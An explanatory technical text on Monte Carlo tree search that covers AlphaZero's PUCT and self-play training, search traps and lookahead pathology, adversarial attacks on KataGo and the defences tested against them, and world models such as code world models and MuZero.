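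The version that played Lee learned its first policy from expert human games. To evaluate a leaf, it averaged the value network's prediction with the result of one playout, in which a simpler and much faster policy chose the moves for both sides. Later versions dropped the playouts. AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, also dropped the human games and learned entirely by playing itself. AlphaZero then applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

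The selection rule in these programs is called PUCT. The planner picks the action with the highest

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s,a)}.$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the mean result, $P(s,a)$ is the policy network's probability for the action, and $N(s)$ and $N(s,a)$ are the visit counts. Under this rule, the choice in the earlier example depends on the network's probability for waiting. If that probability is 0.3, the scores with $c = 1.41$ are 1.09 for advancing and 0.82 for waiting, so the planner tries advancing again. If it is 0.6, the scores are 0.97 and 1.09, so the planner tries waiting.

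Unlike UCT, PUCT doesn't force the planner to try every action once. After 1,600 simulations, an untried move with a probability of 0.0001 has a bonus of less than 0.006, so the search may never try it. This saves a lot of work when the network is right. During training, AlphaZero adds random noise to the probabilities at the root so that moves the network underrates are still tried sometimes. PUCT's bonus, proportional to $t^{1/2}/s$, also has the polynomial form that Shah and colleagues recommend, although it came from practice, not from their theorem.

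### How search results train the network

After each search in a self-play game, AlphaZero converts the visit counts at the root into move probabilities π. For example, counts of 14 and 6 become 0.7 and 0.3. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024) give the general formula, which makes a move's probability proportional to $N^{1/\tau}$, where N is its visit count. Lowering the "temperature" τ gives the most-visited move a higher probability. With τ = 0.5, the same counts become 0.84 and 0.16.

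The program plays a move drawn from π, stores the position with its π, and adds the game's result $z$ at the end: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, train one network to output both the move probabilities $p$ and the value $v$ by minimising

$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \ln p_a + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

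The first term shrinks as the predicted value gets closer to the real result. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities match those from the search. If the search probabilities π are (0.7, 0.3), the second term is 0.693 for a network that outputs (0.5, 0.5) and 0.611 for one that outputs (0.7, 0.3). The last term keeps the network's weights θ from growing too large.

The network thus learns to predict in one step what the search took hundreds of simulations to find. The next search starts from these better predictions and can improve on them. The search provides a target for every move, even in lost games, so training doesn't rely on the final result alone to identify which of 300 moves was the mistake.

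The improvement isn't guaranteed, as Jang explains in the fuller transcript of the interview with Dwarkesh Podcast. If the programs resign lost games early, late positions disappear from the training data and the value network gets worse at evaluating them. Its errors then spread up the tree, and the search can recommend a worse move than the policy network would have chosen alone. One remedy is to forbid resignation in about 10% of the games. Running too few simulations can also make the search's choice worse than the policy network's.

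Shah and colleagues prove that alternating between search and learning works for a simpler learner, which estimates a state's value from the nearest states it has already searched. The number of samples needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ grows roughly as $\varepsilon^{-(d+4)}$, where $d$ is the number of variables in the state. For a robot arm with fourteen variables, halving the error would take about 262,000 times as many samples. They show that no method can do much better in the worst case. Go programs train with far less data than such a formula would suggest, presumably because Go positions have patterns that a neural network can learn.

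### AlphaZero against the alpha-beta engines

In 2017, Silver and colleagues played AlphaZero against Stockfish and against Elmo, a champion shogi engine. Each match had 100 games, with one minute per move.

| Opponent | AlphaZero won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish (chess) | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Elmo (shogi) | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| AlphaGo Zero, trained for three days (Go) | 60 | – | 40 |

AlphaZero won while searching far fewer positions. In chess, it searched 60,000 positions per second, against roughly 60 million for Stockfish, according to DeepMind (2018); the 2017 paper gave 80,000 and 70 million. AlphaZero also gained more strength from extra thinking time than either engine did, which contradicted a common belief that alpha-beta search was inherently better for chess and shogi.

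The match conditions make the size of AlphaZero's lead hard to interpret. AlphaZero ran on four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, while Stockfish ran 64 threads on ordinary processors. Stockfish examined 70 million positions per second, or about 4.2 billion per minute, but its transposition table had only one gigabyte of memory, too little to store most of them. Training AlphaZero required 5,000 TPUs to generate games and another 64 to update the network.

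*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that one method could be both general and strong. Stockfish, which uses alpha-beta search, has since retaken the lead in chess, though training data from Leela helped.

### Choosing a budget and reusing the tree

Jang says a Go program usually runs 200 to 2,048 simulations per move, with tens of thousands in the match against Lee. During training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds.

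A robot that can simulate only 100 steps in the time available gets about ten simulations if it evaluates leaves with ten-round playouts. With a value function, it can run up to 100 if it stores the results of earlier model calls and needs only one new call per simulation. That is enough to follow a promising line well beyond the third round, where it ran out of time to build the full tree, though it then spends fewer simulations on the other lines.

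The planner can also keep part of the tree between moves. Suppose 900 of 1,000 simulations tried the action the robot then takes, and the forklift stands still, as it does in 60% of those 900. About 540 simulations have already passed through the new state, so the planner can make that state the new root and continue. If the robot observes a state that isn't in the tree, or corrects its model, the planner has to start again. Jang's program throws the tree away after every move, which is simpler and avoids carrying old errors forward.

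### Large and continuous sets of actions

So far the robot has only been able to wait or advance. If it can choose any speed between 0 and 2 metres per second, it has infinitely many actions. Plain UCT would try a new speed in every simulation, so it would learn almost nothing about what to do in the second round.

Progressive widening solves this by limiting the number of actions under consideration. After $n$ visits to a state, the planner may have tried at most

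$$k = \lceil C\,n^{\alpha} \rceil$$

different actions there, with α between 0 and 1. If it has tried fewer, it adds a new one, chosen at random or by a policy network. Otherwise it applies the usual score to the actions it already has. With $C = 1$ and $α = 0.5$, the planner compares 10 speeds after 100 visits and 100 speeds after 10,000. A larger α covers more of the range but leaves fewer simulations for each speed.

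A large number of environment moves causes the same problem. With ten forklifts, each of the robot's actions has 59,049 possible replies, and most of 900 sampled replies would lead to states the search had not seen. Kocsis and Szepesvári note that when states rarely repeat, UCT does no better than sampling without selection. The planner can apply widening here too, keeping 30 sampled next states after 900 visits and returning to each about 30 times. Any reply outside those 30 does not affect the decision, even if it leads to a collision.

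Convergence proofs for continuous problems came later than those for finite ones. *Continuous Upper Confidence Trees with Polynomial Exploration*, by Auger, Couëtoux and Teytaud, studies a version of UCT with a polynomial bonus, like the corrected UCT. *POLY-HOOT* extends Shah and colleagues' analysis to continuous spaces and proves that its estimate gets arbitrarily close to the best possible value, again at a polynomial rate.

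Another approach avoids keeping separate statistics for every state. In *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, Fickinger, Hu and colleagues (2021) briefly retrain a policy network before each move, using simulated play from the current state, so that what it learns in one state carries over to similar ones. They tested this on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards. Looking one move ahead took 69 seconds, compared with 4 seconds for an older search that handled each state separately. Looking three moves ahead took 88 seconds, while the older search could not practically reach that depth. Their method also did better than MCTS in Ms. Pac-Man.

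### What it costs to build one now

Jang says that rebuilding AlphaGo, which once took a DeepMind research team and millions of dollars, now takes a few thousand dollars of rented computing. Part of the saving comes from KataGo, an open-source Go program released by David Wu, which cut the computation needed to train a strong player from scratch by a factor of 40.

Jang published the code for *AutoGo*, which runs on a cluster of four graphics cards. Anthropic's Claude ran the experiments under Jang's direction. The best resulting model wins 77% of its games against a recent KataGo release.

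That price may not include everything the program depends on. Jang recommends starting from games by human experts or an existing Go program, because search is wasted until the value network can judge a position. A project that follows this advice benefits from computing that someone else has paid for. Go also has exact rules that take very little computation to simulate, while a planner for a warehouse robot would first have to obtain its rules.

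## When sampling misses the reply that matters

MCTS can choose a losing move even when it simulates the game's rules exactly. It values an action by averaging simulated results, and one disastrous reply among many harmless ones barely changes the average until the search chooses that reply nearly every time.

### Shallow traps

Take the two-cell version of the lane with the forklift at 3. With the usual probabilities, a robot that sets off and keeps going collides 7% of the time and otherwise crosses in three rounds, for an average total of

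$$0.93 \times 7 + 0.07 \times (-2) = 6.37.$$

Waiting first can earn at most 6, so setting off immediately looks better on average. But a hostile forklift can always hit a robot that sets off immediately, by moving two cells closer and then one more.

*On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2010) calls this a search trap. The player to move is "at risk" if some available move would let the opponent force a win. The state after that move is a level-$k$ trap if the forced win takes $k$ plies. The forklift needs three plies (its own move, the robot's, and its own again), so the robot has entered a level-3 trap. The definition matters only for small $k$, because an opponent is unlikely to find a very deep win.

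If the planner treats the forklift as an adversary, MCTS soon finds this trap because there are only three replies to try. Chess has about 30 moves per position. Suppose exactly one of the 30 works for the opponent at each of its turns. A random playout then follows the winning line once in 900 tries from a level-3 trap, and once in 27,000 from a level-5 trap. The losing move's average stays close to the other moves' averages until the search concentrates on the right replies.

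Ramanujan and colleagues looked for traps in 200 grandmaster games and in 200 games by a program that chose a third of its moves at random and the rest with the GNU Chess evaluation function. Roughly 12% of the grandmaster positions 47 plies into the game had a trap at level 5 or below. In the semi-random games, the figure was as high as 15%.

They then gave UCT as many nodes as a minimax search would need to find the trap, and compared UCT's estimates for three moves. Estimates run from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, so the trap move should score close to −1. Each row is one chess position.

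| Trap | UCT's best move | Minimax's best move | Trap move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | −0.083 | −0.092 | −0.250 |
| Level 3 | +0.020 | +0.013 | −0.012 |
| Level 5 | −0.056 | −0.063 | −0.066 |
| Level 7 | +0.011 | +0.009 | +0.004 |

UCT ranked the trap move below the other two each time, so it would have avoided these four traps. But at levels 5 and 7, the trap move scored only about 0.01 below the best move, even though it guaranteed a loss.

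Extra simulations often failed to correct the estimate in deeper traps. In a second experiment, UCT started from the trap itself, so every simulation passed through it. At level 3 the estimate quickly fell to −1. At levels 5 and 7 it generally stayed above −0.15, even after UCT had visited ten times as many nodes as minimax needed, although some level-7 runs found the win. UCT spent much of its time searching deeper than the opponent's winning line, with nearly 70% spent below ply 5 in the level-5 trap and nearly 95% below ply 7 in the level-7 trap.

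A good evaluation function doesn't necessarily fix this. In *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010) replaced UCT's random playouts with the GNU Chess evaluation. With 50,000 iterations per move, this version of UCT was only about as strong as a two-ply minimax search using the same evaluation. They also checked 50 grandmaster games for "soft traps", which let the opponent force a large advantage rather than an outright win, and found at least one in 52% of the games.

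However, UCT beat minimax when neither side had any chess knowledge, scoring between 74% and 96% against searches of two to six plies that explored about as many nodes.

Go probably has few shallow traps, because the player with more territory across the whole board wins, and one short sequence of moves rarely decides the winner. This may help explain why MCTS succeeded in Go first. AlphaZero's later results in chess suggest that a strong neural network can detect many of the traps that random playouts miss.

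### A tree built to mislead UCT

Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that UCT eventually finds the best action. Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, built a tree on which this takes far too long to be useful.

The tree has no opponent and no randomness. The agent makes up to $D$ choices. At each one, action 2 ends the run and action 1 continues to the next choice. Stopping at the first choice gives a reward of $1 - 1/D$, stopping at the second gives $1 - 2/D$, and so on down to 0 at the last. An agent that picks action 1 every time gets 1. With $D = 10$, the rewards for stopping are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and so on down to 0, and the agent can reach the full reward of 1 only by continuing past the choice where stopping gives 0.

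Until the planner finds that reward, every simulation that begins with action 1 returns 0.8 or less, against 0.9 for action 2. It tries action 1 again only when the exploration bonus makes up the difference. Let $m_d$ be the number of simulations that have passed through the state reached by choosing action 1 $d$ times. On the simulation that finally reaches the reward, action 1 must win the comparison at every level, although its mean is at least $1/D$ lower. With UCT's standard bonus, this requires

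$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln m_{d-1}}{m_d}} \geq \frac{1}{D}, \quad \text{so} \quad m_{d-1} \geq e^{\,m_d/(2D^2)}.$$

For $D = 10$, the state after the first action 1 can have 5,000 visits only if the root has had at least $e^{25}$, or about 7 × 10<sup>10</sup>. The same relation links each state to the one before it, so the exponentials are nested. Each state must also have at least twice as many visits as the next one along the path. Together, these two rules imply more than 10<sup>7,500</sup> simulations for a tree of depth 16. A complete binary tree of that depth has 65,536 leaves, which a computer could check in well under a second.

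Coquelin and Munos also tried the larger bonus $\sqrt{\sqrt{m_{d-1}}/m_d}$. It gives

$$m_{d-1} \geq \left(\frac{m_d}{D^2}\right)^2,$$

so the required visits are roughly squared at each level instead of exponentiated. The total is still doubly exponential in the depth. This bonus has the same form as the one in Shah and colleagues' corrected theorem, whose error of order $n^{-1/2}$ can therefore hide an enormous constant when the tree is deep.

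Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, fixed an oversight in the original proofs and extended the argument to AlphaZero's PUCT rule. They assume that the policy network gives both actions a probability of one half. If $c$ is half the PUCT constant, the condition becomes

$$\frac{c\sqrt{m_{d-1}}}{m_d + 1} \geq \frac{1}{D}, \quad \text{so} \quad m_{d-1} \geq \left(\frac{m_d}{cD}\right)^2.$$

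With a PUCT constant of 4 and a depth of 20, this is more than 10<sup>100</sup> simulations, whereas breadth-first search would need about a million steps.

Orseau and Munos point out that a program could escape the bound by never visiting a finished line twice. They rule this out by imagining a tree that never ends, so no line ever counts as finished. A policy network that strongly favoured action 1 would also help, but it would have to learn this preference elsewhere, because the results in this tree get steadily worse until the last step.

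### When more search makes the decision worse

On that tree, UCT is slow to improve. It can also start with good decisions and then get worse as its budget grows. Researchers observed this "lookahead pathology" in minimax search in the 1980s, and *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) showed that it can occur in UCT too.

One study used artificial two-player games, generated so that every position is a win for one side. A player in a lost position has only losing moves. A player in a won position has one move that is sure to keep the win, and each of the other moves loses it with probability γ, called the critical rate. At γ = 1, every won position has exactly one winning move.

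Suppose there are two moves per position, γ = 1, and the agent must choose between its one winning move and a losing one. The rules determine what share of the positions further down are wins for the agent:

| Plies after the agent's move | After the winning move | After the losing move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 5 | 68.8% | 65.6% |
| 7 | 67.2% | 66.4% |

If a planner explores evenly and averages the evaluations it finds, its estimates for good and bad moves get closer together as it searches deeper, even if every evaluation is perfect. Backing up the same evaluations by minimax would give the right answer at any depth.

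Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that UCT's accuracy falls towards that of a random guess if γ = 1 and the exploration constant is large enough. The theorem requires a very large constant, about 8,500 for a search of 1,000 nodes, but they found the same decline in experiments at much lower values. They ran UCT on 500 games for each combination of settings, with budgets from 10 to 100,000 iterations and evaluations that imitated the errors of a real chess engine.

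At γ = 1, more search led to worse decisions under every setting tested. At γ = 0.9, this happened mainly with many moves per position and a large exploration constant, and at γ = 0.5 it almost disappeared. Minimax with the same imperfect evaluations also got worse with more search, particularly when γ was 0.7 or higher, so the averaging in UCT isn't the only cause of the problem.

About 40–50% of the sampled chess positions had a critical rate above 0.9, according to 20-ply Stockfish searches. This doesn't mean that UCT gets worse with more search in half of all chess positions, because the experiments didn't look for the pathology in chess itself. The critical rate also changes from move to move in a real game, while in the artificial games it stays fixed for 50 plies. But the result complicates the obvious answer to Coquelin and Munos, which is to explore more.

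### Beating a superhuman Go program

The attacks on KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, are an example from real games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo.

The attacker learned by playing a frozen copy of KataGo, and only from its own moves, so that it would not learn to imitate its opponent. It also used MCTS, but at KataGo's turns in the search it drew moves from KataGo's policy network. The team could query this network on any position but did not use its internal weights. The attacker started from random play, so it first faced early, weaker versions of KataGo, then the latest version with more and more search.

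The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game with the attacker ahead on points. This worked only when KataGo used little or no search. The team added a hand-written rule that stopped the attack completely, then trained again.

The second attacker lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then captured the ring. (In Go, a player captures a connected group by occupying every empty point next to it.) Training this attacker took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

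| KataGo's simulations per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% of 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% of 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% of 50 |
| 10 million | 72% of 50 |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 simulations per move. Running ten million can take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer. The attacker, which used 600 simulations per move, loses to human amateurs.

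KataGo had an exact model of the rules in all of these games. Its value network typically estimated KataGo's chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, then reversed its prediction shortly before the end, often one move before losing the ring. The same network guides the search, so an error in its evaluation can both hide the capture and steer the search away from the moves that lead to it. More search helps, but too slowly to be a practical defence.

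People can also use the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then played without computer help. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, including a win after giving the bot nine handicap stones. A human professional with that advantage would almost certainly beat anyone. Pelrine also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 simulations per move. Other players have since reproduced the attack against several Go programs.

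### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from ring positions. The original attack stopped working, but after further training the attacker won 47% of its games against a May 2023 version of KataGo at 4,096 simulations.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. One alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, training KataGo against each new attacker. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that the convolutional design might be the cause of the weakness, because a network that works locally could fail to detect that a large group forms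 a ring.

| Defence | Attack | Simulations per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same version | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Same version | Ring, by a newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
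| Same version | Same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The "gift" attack was new. KataGo gave away two stones for no reason, then couldn't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. The other attacks were all variations on the ring. A person who understood one could easily defend against the rest, but KataGo's training against one didn't carry over to the others.

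The defences had some effect. More search cut the new attacker's success against the nine-round version from 81% to 4%, a drop it had not produced for the original KataGo. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computing. During the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them, so faster ways to generate attacks might allow a more complete defence. They suggest that the underlying weakness may come from self-play, in which a program meets only opponents that share its misjudgements.

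In summer 2026 KataGo released new networks based on transformers, and AI Sensei, a service that analyses Go games, reported that they misread complicated fights less often. This is an improvement in ordinary play, but the vision transformer in the 2024 experiments also played at a professional level and still lost to the ring attack. The new networks therefore need their own test against a freshly trained attacker.

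In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap in his favour, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). He still wasn't confident of beating it consistently on those terms. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that KataGo could consider 26,000 variations in its 20 seconds per move. Shin won by playing strong Go with a head start, whereas Pelrine gave KataGo a much larger head start and won by exploiting one mistake.

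### Making the search more careful

Trees like Coquelin and Munos's may be rare, which is one defence of MCTS. Nguyen and Ramanujan give a reason to expect this in two-player games. A winning strategy has to answer every move by the opponent, so it leads to many winning leaves, and a designer can't hide the win behind a single one. Most games of Go also contain no ring attack. But rarity offers little protection against an opponent who is looking for the rare case, and roughly one in eight of the grandmaster positions at 47 plies had a shallow trap that nobody had designed.

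A more practical answer is to add exact reasoning to the search, as in one version called MCTS-Solver. When a simulation reaches a finished game, the planner records the result as proven instead of just adding it to an average. An action is a proven loss against an adversary if any reply to it leads to a proven loss, and a state is a proven loss if all the agent's actions there are. In the two-cell lane, finding the forklift's winning sequence would be enough to rule out setting off at 3, however well the other simulations went.

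The planner still has to reach the losing line before it can prove anything. It can do so reliably by also running a short minimax search from the current state. Searching two full rounds of the crossing is enough to find this trap and covers at most 36 lines. In chess, searching even a few plies takes much longer, and the search would miss a deeper trap.

The planner can also keep MCTS's selective tree and change only how it combines values. Ramanujan and Selman (2011), in *Trade-Offs in Sampling-Based Adversarial Planning*, tried this on Mancala, a board game in which players move stones between pits. They evaluated positions by the difference in captured stones, and passed the maximum or minimum value up the tree instead of the average. The hybrid beat an alpha-beta search, the original UCT, and a version of UCT that used the same evaluation but averaged the values.

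This works only if single evaluations are fairly reliable. With random playouts, taking the maximum tends to select lucky results, so averaging is better for states with few visits and minimax is better for states with many. The choice depends on evaluation quality as well as on whether there is an opponent.

*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) applies a similar idea to uncertain probabilities and includes a proof that its planner, Robust-Power-UCT, converges. The planner backs up the worst expected value over a set of possible reward and transition probabilities. It uses the earlier robust equation within MCTS, for cases where assuming a full adversary would be too pessimistic.

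Other exploration bonuses have better guarantees but can make the search much slower. Coquelin and Munos analysed one that is much larger near the root, where a good result may take longest to appear. It replaces the double exponential in the guarantee with a single one. On a tree of depth 10, which has only 1,024 leaves, it multiplies the uncertainty term for the root's two actions by about 4,755. The planner would try both actions almost equally for millions of simulations, even if one led only to zeros and the other only to ones.

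They also proposed treating every leaf as an arm of one large bandit problem and passing the highest upper bound up the tree. This avoids UCT's worst behaviour, but the error bound still grows with the number of leaves. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) credits Cömer and colleagues (2025) with extending the convergence results for polynomial bonuses such as Shah and colleagues' from deterministic problems to stochastic ones.

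### Signs of trouble

The simplest check is to run the planner on the same state with different budgets, such as 100, 1,000 and 10,000 simulations. If the preferred action keeps changing, the search hasn't settled. A stable choice is less conclusive, since UCT would keep choosing the wrong action on Coquelin and Munos's tree at any practical budget. Where the right answers are known, Nguyen and Ramanujan recommend plotting accuracy against budget before deployment, because accuracy that falls as the budget grows is a direct sign of lookahead pathology.

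Search budgets are sometimes too small for such a curve to mean much. *Exploit More, Explore Smarter for Budget-Constrained Agentic Search* (2026) studies searches limited to tens to hundreds of evaluations, and argues that UCT's convergence guarantees are of little use at that scale. In those searches, UCT tends to build wide, shallow trees that never follow a promising line very far. A user can spot this by checking the tree's depth and how evenly the visits are spread.

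Before it acts, the planner can compare the results of MCTS with those of a shallow full-width search. A large disagreement is another warning, especially if the shallow search finds a forced loss.

A sudden fall in the estimated value is easy to log but may come too late. In some games against the attacker, KataGo's predicted chance of winning fluctuated before settling on a loss, which would have given a few moves' notice. Often, though, the drop came just one move before the capture. The position before the drop can still serve as a test case and as training data.

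These signs might not appear in normal use. Enthusiasts and professionals had played and analysed games with KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited its weaknesses before they trained a program to look for them.

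## Giving the search its rules

KataGo lost to the ring attack even though it had an exact copy of the rules of Go. Outside board games, a planner usually has only an approximate model of its environment, so it can search well and still choose badly because the model predicts something that won't happen.

### What a model has to supply

At every node, the search needs the legal actions, the next state, whether the run has ended, and the reward. A short program supplies all four for the crossing. The argument `cells` is the forklift's move, which the search either draws at random or picks as an adversary would.

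```
GONE = 9                       # robot: 0 = near side, 1 = lane, 2 = far side

def legal_actions(robot, forklift):
    return ["wait", "advance"]

def has_ended(robot, forklift):
    return robot == 2 or (robot == 1 and forklift == 0)

def next_state(robot, forklift, action, cells):
    if action == "advance":
        robot = robot + 1
    if has_ended(robot, forklift):
        return robot, forklift
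    if forklift == 0:
        return robot, GONE
    if forklift != GONE:
        forklift = max(forklift - cells, 0)
    return robot, forklift

def reward(robot, forklift):   # for the round that led to this state
    return 9 if robot == 2 else -1
```

If the agent can't see the whole state, the search also needs a function that gives the states that fit the agent's observations. Suppose a rack hides the forklift when it is at 3 or 2, and the robot knows that it started at 3. The robot waits one round and still can't see it. A two-cell move would have brought the forklift into view, so it either stood still (probability 0.6) or moved one cell (0.3). The true state is therefore (near, 3) with probability 2/3 and (near, 2) with probability 1/3. Advancing now leads to a collision with probability 1/3 × 0.1, or about 3.3%.

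Information-set MCTS is a common way to search here. Each simulation starts from one of the possible states, drawn at random, but situations that look the same to the agent share one set of counts across all simulations. A simpler method, determinised MCTS, runs a separate search from each drawn state and takes a vote. This can go wrong because each search treats its drawn state as known to the agent. Under a rule against any risk of collision, searches from (near, 3) would vote to advance and those from (near, 2) would vote to wait. Advancing would win about two to one, even though the robot can't rule out (near, 2), where advancing is dangerous.

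### Simulators written by hand

People wrote the rules that AlphaZero uses in its search, and the open-source library OpenSpiel has ready-made simulators for many other games. A hand-written simulator is fast, and a programmer can read it line by line. For a small game, a computer can compare it with the official rules in every reachable state.

A physical environment has no official rules to check a simulator against. The programmer has to decide what matters, such as whether the floor is ever wet, and how a forklift behaves when its driver is reversing. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) notes that robot controllers tuned in simulation routinely exploit differences between simulated and real physics. Writing the simulator also takes time, and a new environment needs a new one.

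### Programs written by a language model

A language model can write the simulator instead. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's leading model, in *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025). They call the resulting program a code world model.

The method gives Gemini a record of five randomly played games and a description of the rules, and Gemini writes a Python program with the functions a search needs. Automatic tests then compare the program with every recorded move. If a test fails, Gemini receives the error and tries again, up to 500 times. When choosing a draft to improve, the system favours those that pass many tests or that it has rarely revised. An ordinary search then uses the finished program, running 1,000 simulations per move.

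Gemini also writes evaluation functions. The system has no correct values to test them against, so it picks one by holding a tournament inside the code world model. The evaluation functions helped in only two of the ten games.

Lehrach and colleagues compared this agent with Gemini choosing moves directly and with a search that used the true rules. Both players can see everything in five of the games. Each pairing played 200 matches.

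| Game | Wins against Gemini | Of these, by forfeit | Against search with the true rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | 200 | 200 | 15 wins, 185 losses |
| Connect Four | 200 | 3 | 97 wins, 103 losses |
| Tic-tac-toe | 5 (195 draws) | 0 | 200 draws |
| Generalised tic-tac-toe | 182 | 0 | 125 wins, 75 losses |
| Generalised chess | 200 | 189 | 67 wins, 60 losses, 73 draws |

A player forfeits by making an illegal move or running out of time, and the players weren't told which moves were legal. The backgammon and chess results therefore mostly show that Gemini couldn't follow the rules but its own program could. The Connect Four and generalised tic-tac-toe results are better evidence that the search chose stronger moves.

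The backgammon program matched the true rules on 99.93% of test transitions, but the agent lost 185 of 200 games to a search that used the true rules. The program's few errors are one possible reason.

The other five games hide part of the state: Leduc poker, gin rummy, a bargaining game, and two games invented for the study, Quadranto and Hand of War. The code-model agent beat or matched Gemini in all of them except Hand of War. It won at gin rummy because Gemini forfeited at least 99% of the games. After 500 attempts, the gin rummy program still predicted fewer than 80% of test transitions correctly, and the agent forfeited 94% of its games against the search that used the true rules.

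For these games, Gemini also had to write the function that infers the hidden state. The function proposes a complete history of the game, including the hidden cards, and the code world model replays it. The proposal passes if the replay reproduces what the player saw. This shows that the proposed state is possible, but not that the function proposes each state as often as it should. In the rack example, a function that always returned (near, 3) while the forklift was out of sight would pass, and the robot would drive out.

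The same test works even when the recorded games never reveal the hidden cards. In the bargaining game, the inference function's accuracy then fell from 100% to 67%, but the agent still did at least as well as Gemini.

*Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (Serapio, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes checks that need neither recorded games nor an existing implementation of the game. The checks include playing 100 random games to confirm that the program never crashes, that the same action in the same state always gives the same result, and that only finished games have no legal moves. They also compare the program with about five short scenarios that a stronger language model derives from the written rules. Training on these checks made a small, 3-billion-parameter model better at writing game programs, but games with hidden information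 remained difficult.

The complexity of the rules is another limit. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) reports that planning with verified programs written by a local model with 7 billion parameters worked as well as planning with the true rules. But when the model had to write the whole program in one piece, it failed beyond about eight interacting rules.

### MuZero's learned model

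Some environments are hard to describe in either words or code. DeepMind's MuZero learns its model from experience instead, and matched AlphaZero in Go, chess and shogi. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, describe its three functions:

- The representation function $h$ turns the current observation into a list of numbers, the latent state: $z_0 = h(s)$.
- The dynamics function $g$ takes a latent state and an action, and predicts the next latent state and the reward: $(z_{k+1}, u_k) = g(z_k, a_k)$.
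- The prediction function $f$ gives move probabilities and a value for a latent state: $(p_k, v_k) = f(z_k)$.

The search runs $h$ once at the root and $g$ each time it adds a node. It uses the outputs of $f$ the way AlphaZero uses its policy and value networks.

During training, MuZero takes a stretch of real play and runs its model forward through the same actions. It adjusts all three functions together so that predicted rewards match the real ones, move probabilities match the search's visit counts, and values match the rewards that followed. The latent state doesn't have to describe the next observation. A model of the crossing could leave out the forklift's colour, which has no effect on reward.

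MuZero still depends on the real rules. It learns from games played under them, starts every search from a real observation, and gets the legal moves at the root from the game. Deeper in the tree, the search can consider illegal moves or continue past the end of the game, so MuZero relies on its network having learned that such moves don't occur.

The dynamics function also predicts a single next state for each action. This suits chess, where the opponent's replies are more actions in the tree. But at the crossing, a planner needs a separate branch for each of the forklift's three moves, so a planner with this model couldn't check that an action is safe against all three.

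Jinke He and colleagues trained 80 MuZero agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), a version of Lunar Lander without randomness, and the Atari game Breakout. They compared the total rewards predicted by the agents' learned models with those in the real environment. The models were generally too inaccurate to evaluate a policy well, and the errors grew as the policy differed more from the one that produced the training data.

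This limits what planning can discover, because a better policy has to act differently from the one that produced the data. A robot that has always waited at (near, 2) has almost no data on what happens when it advances from there.

In all three environments, agents that searched still did substantially better than agents that followed the policy network alone, although the value network may account for part of the gain. He and colleagues found that the policy network also protects the search from the model's errors, because it directs most simulations towards familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. An earlier study they cite found that search during training mattered more than search afterwards in most domains.

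### Planning in predicted video

A learned model can also predict camera images. In *WorldPlanner*, Khorrambakht, Ortiz-Haro and colleagues (2025) trained one for a robot arm with seven joints. An operator moved the arm around and pushed objects for about four hours without a particular goal. The model learned from these recordings to predict the next image, given recent images and the arm's commands. Training took about three days on one graphics card. The predictions stayed close to the real video for 64 steps, or about 11 seconds.

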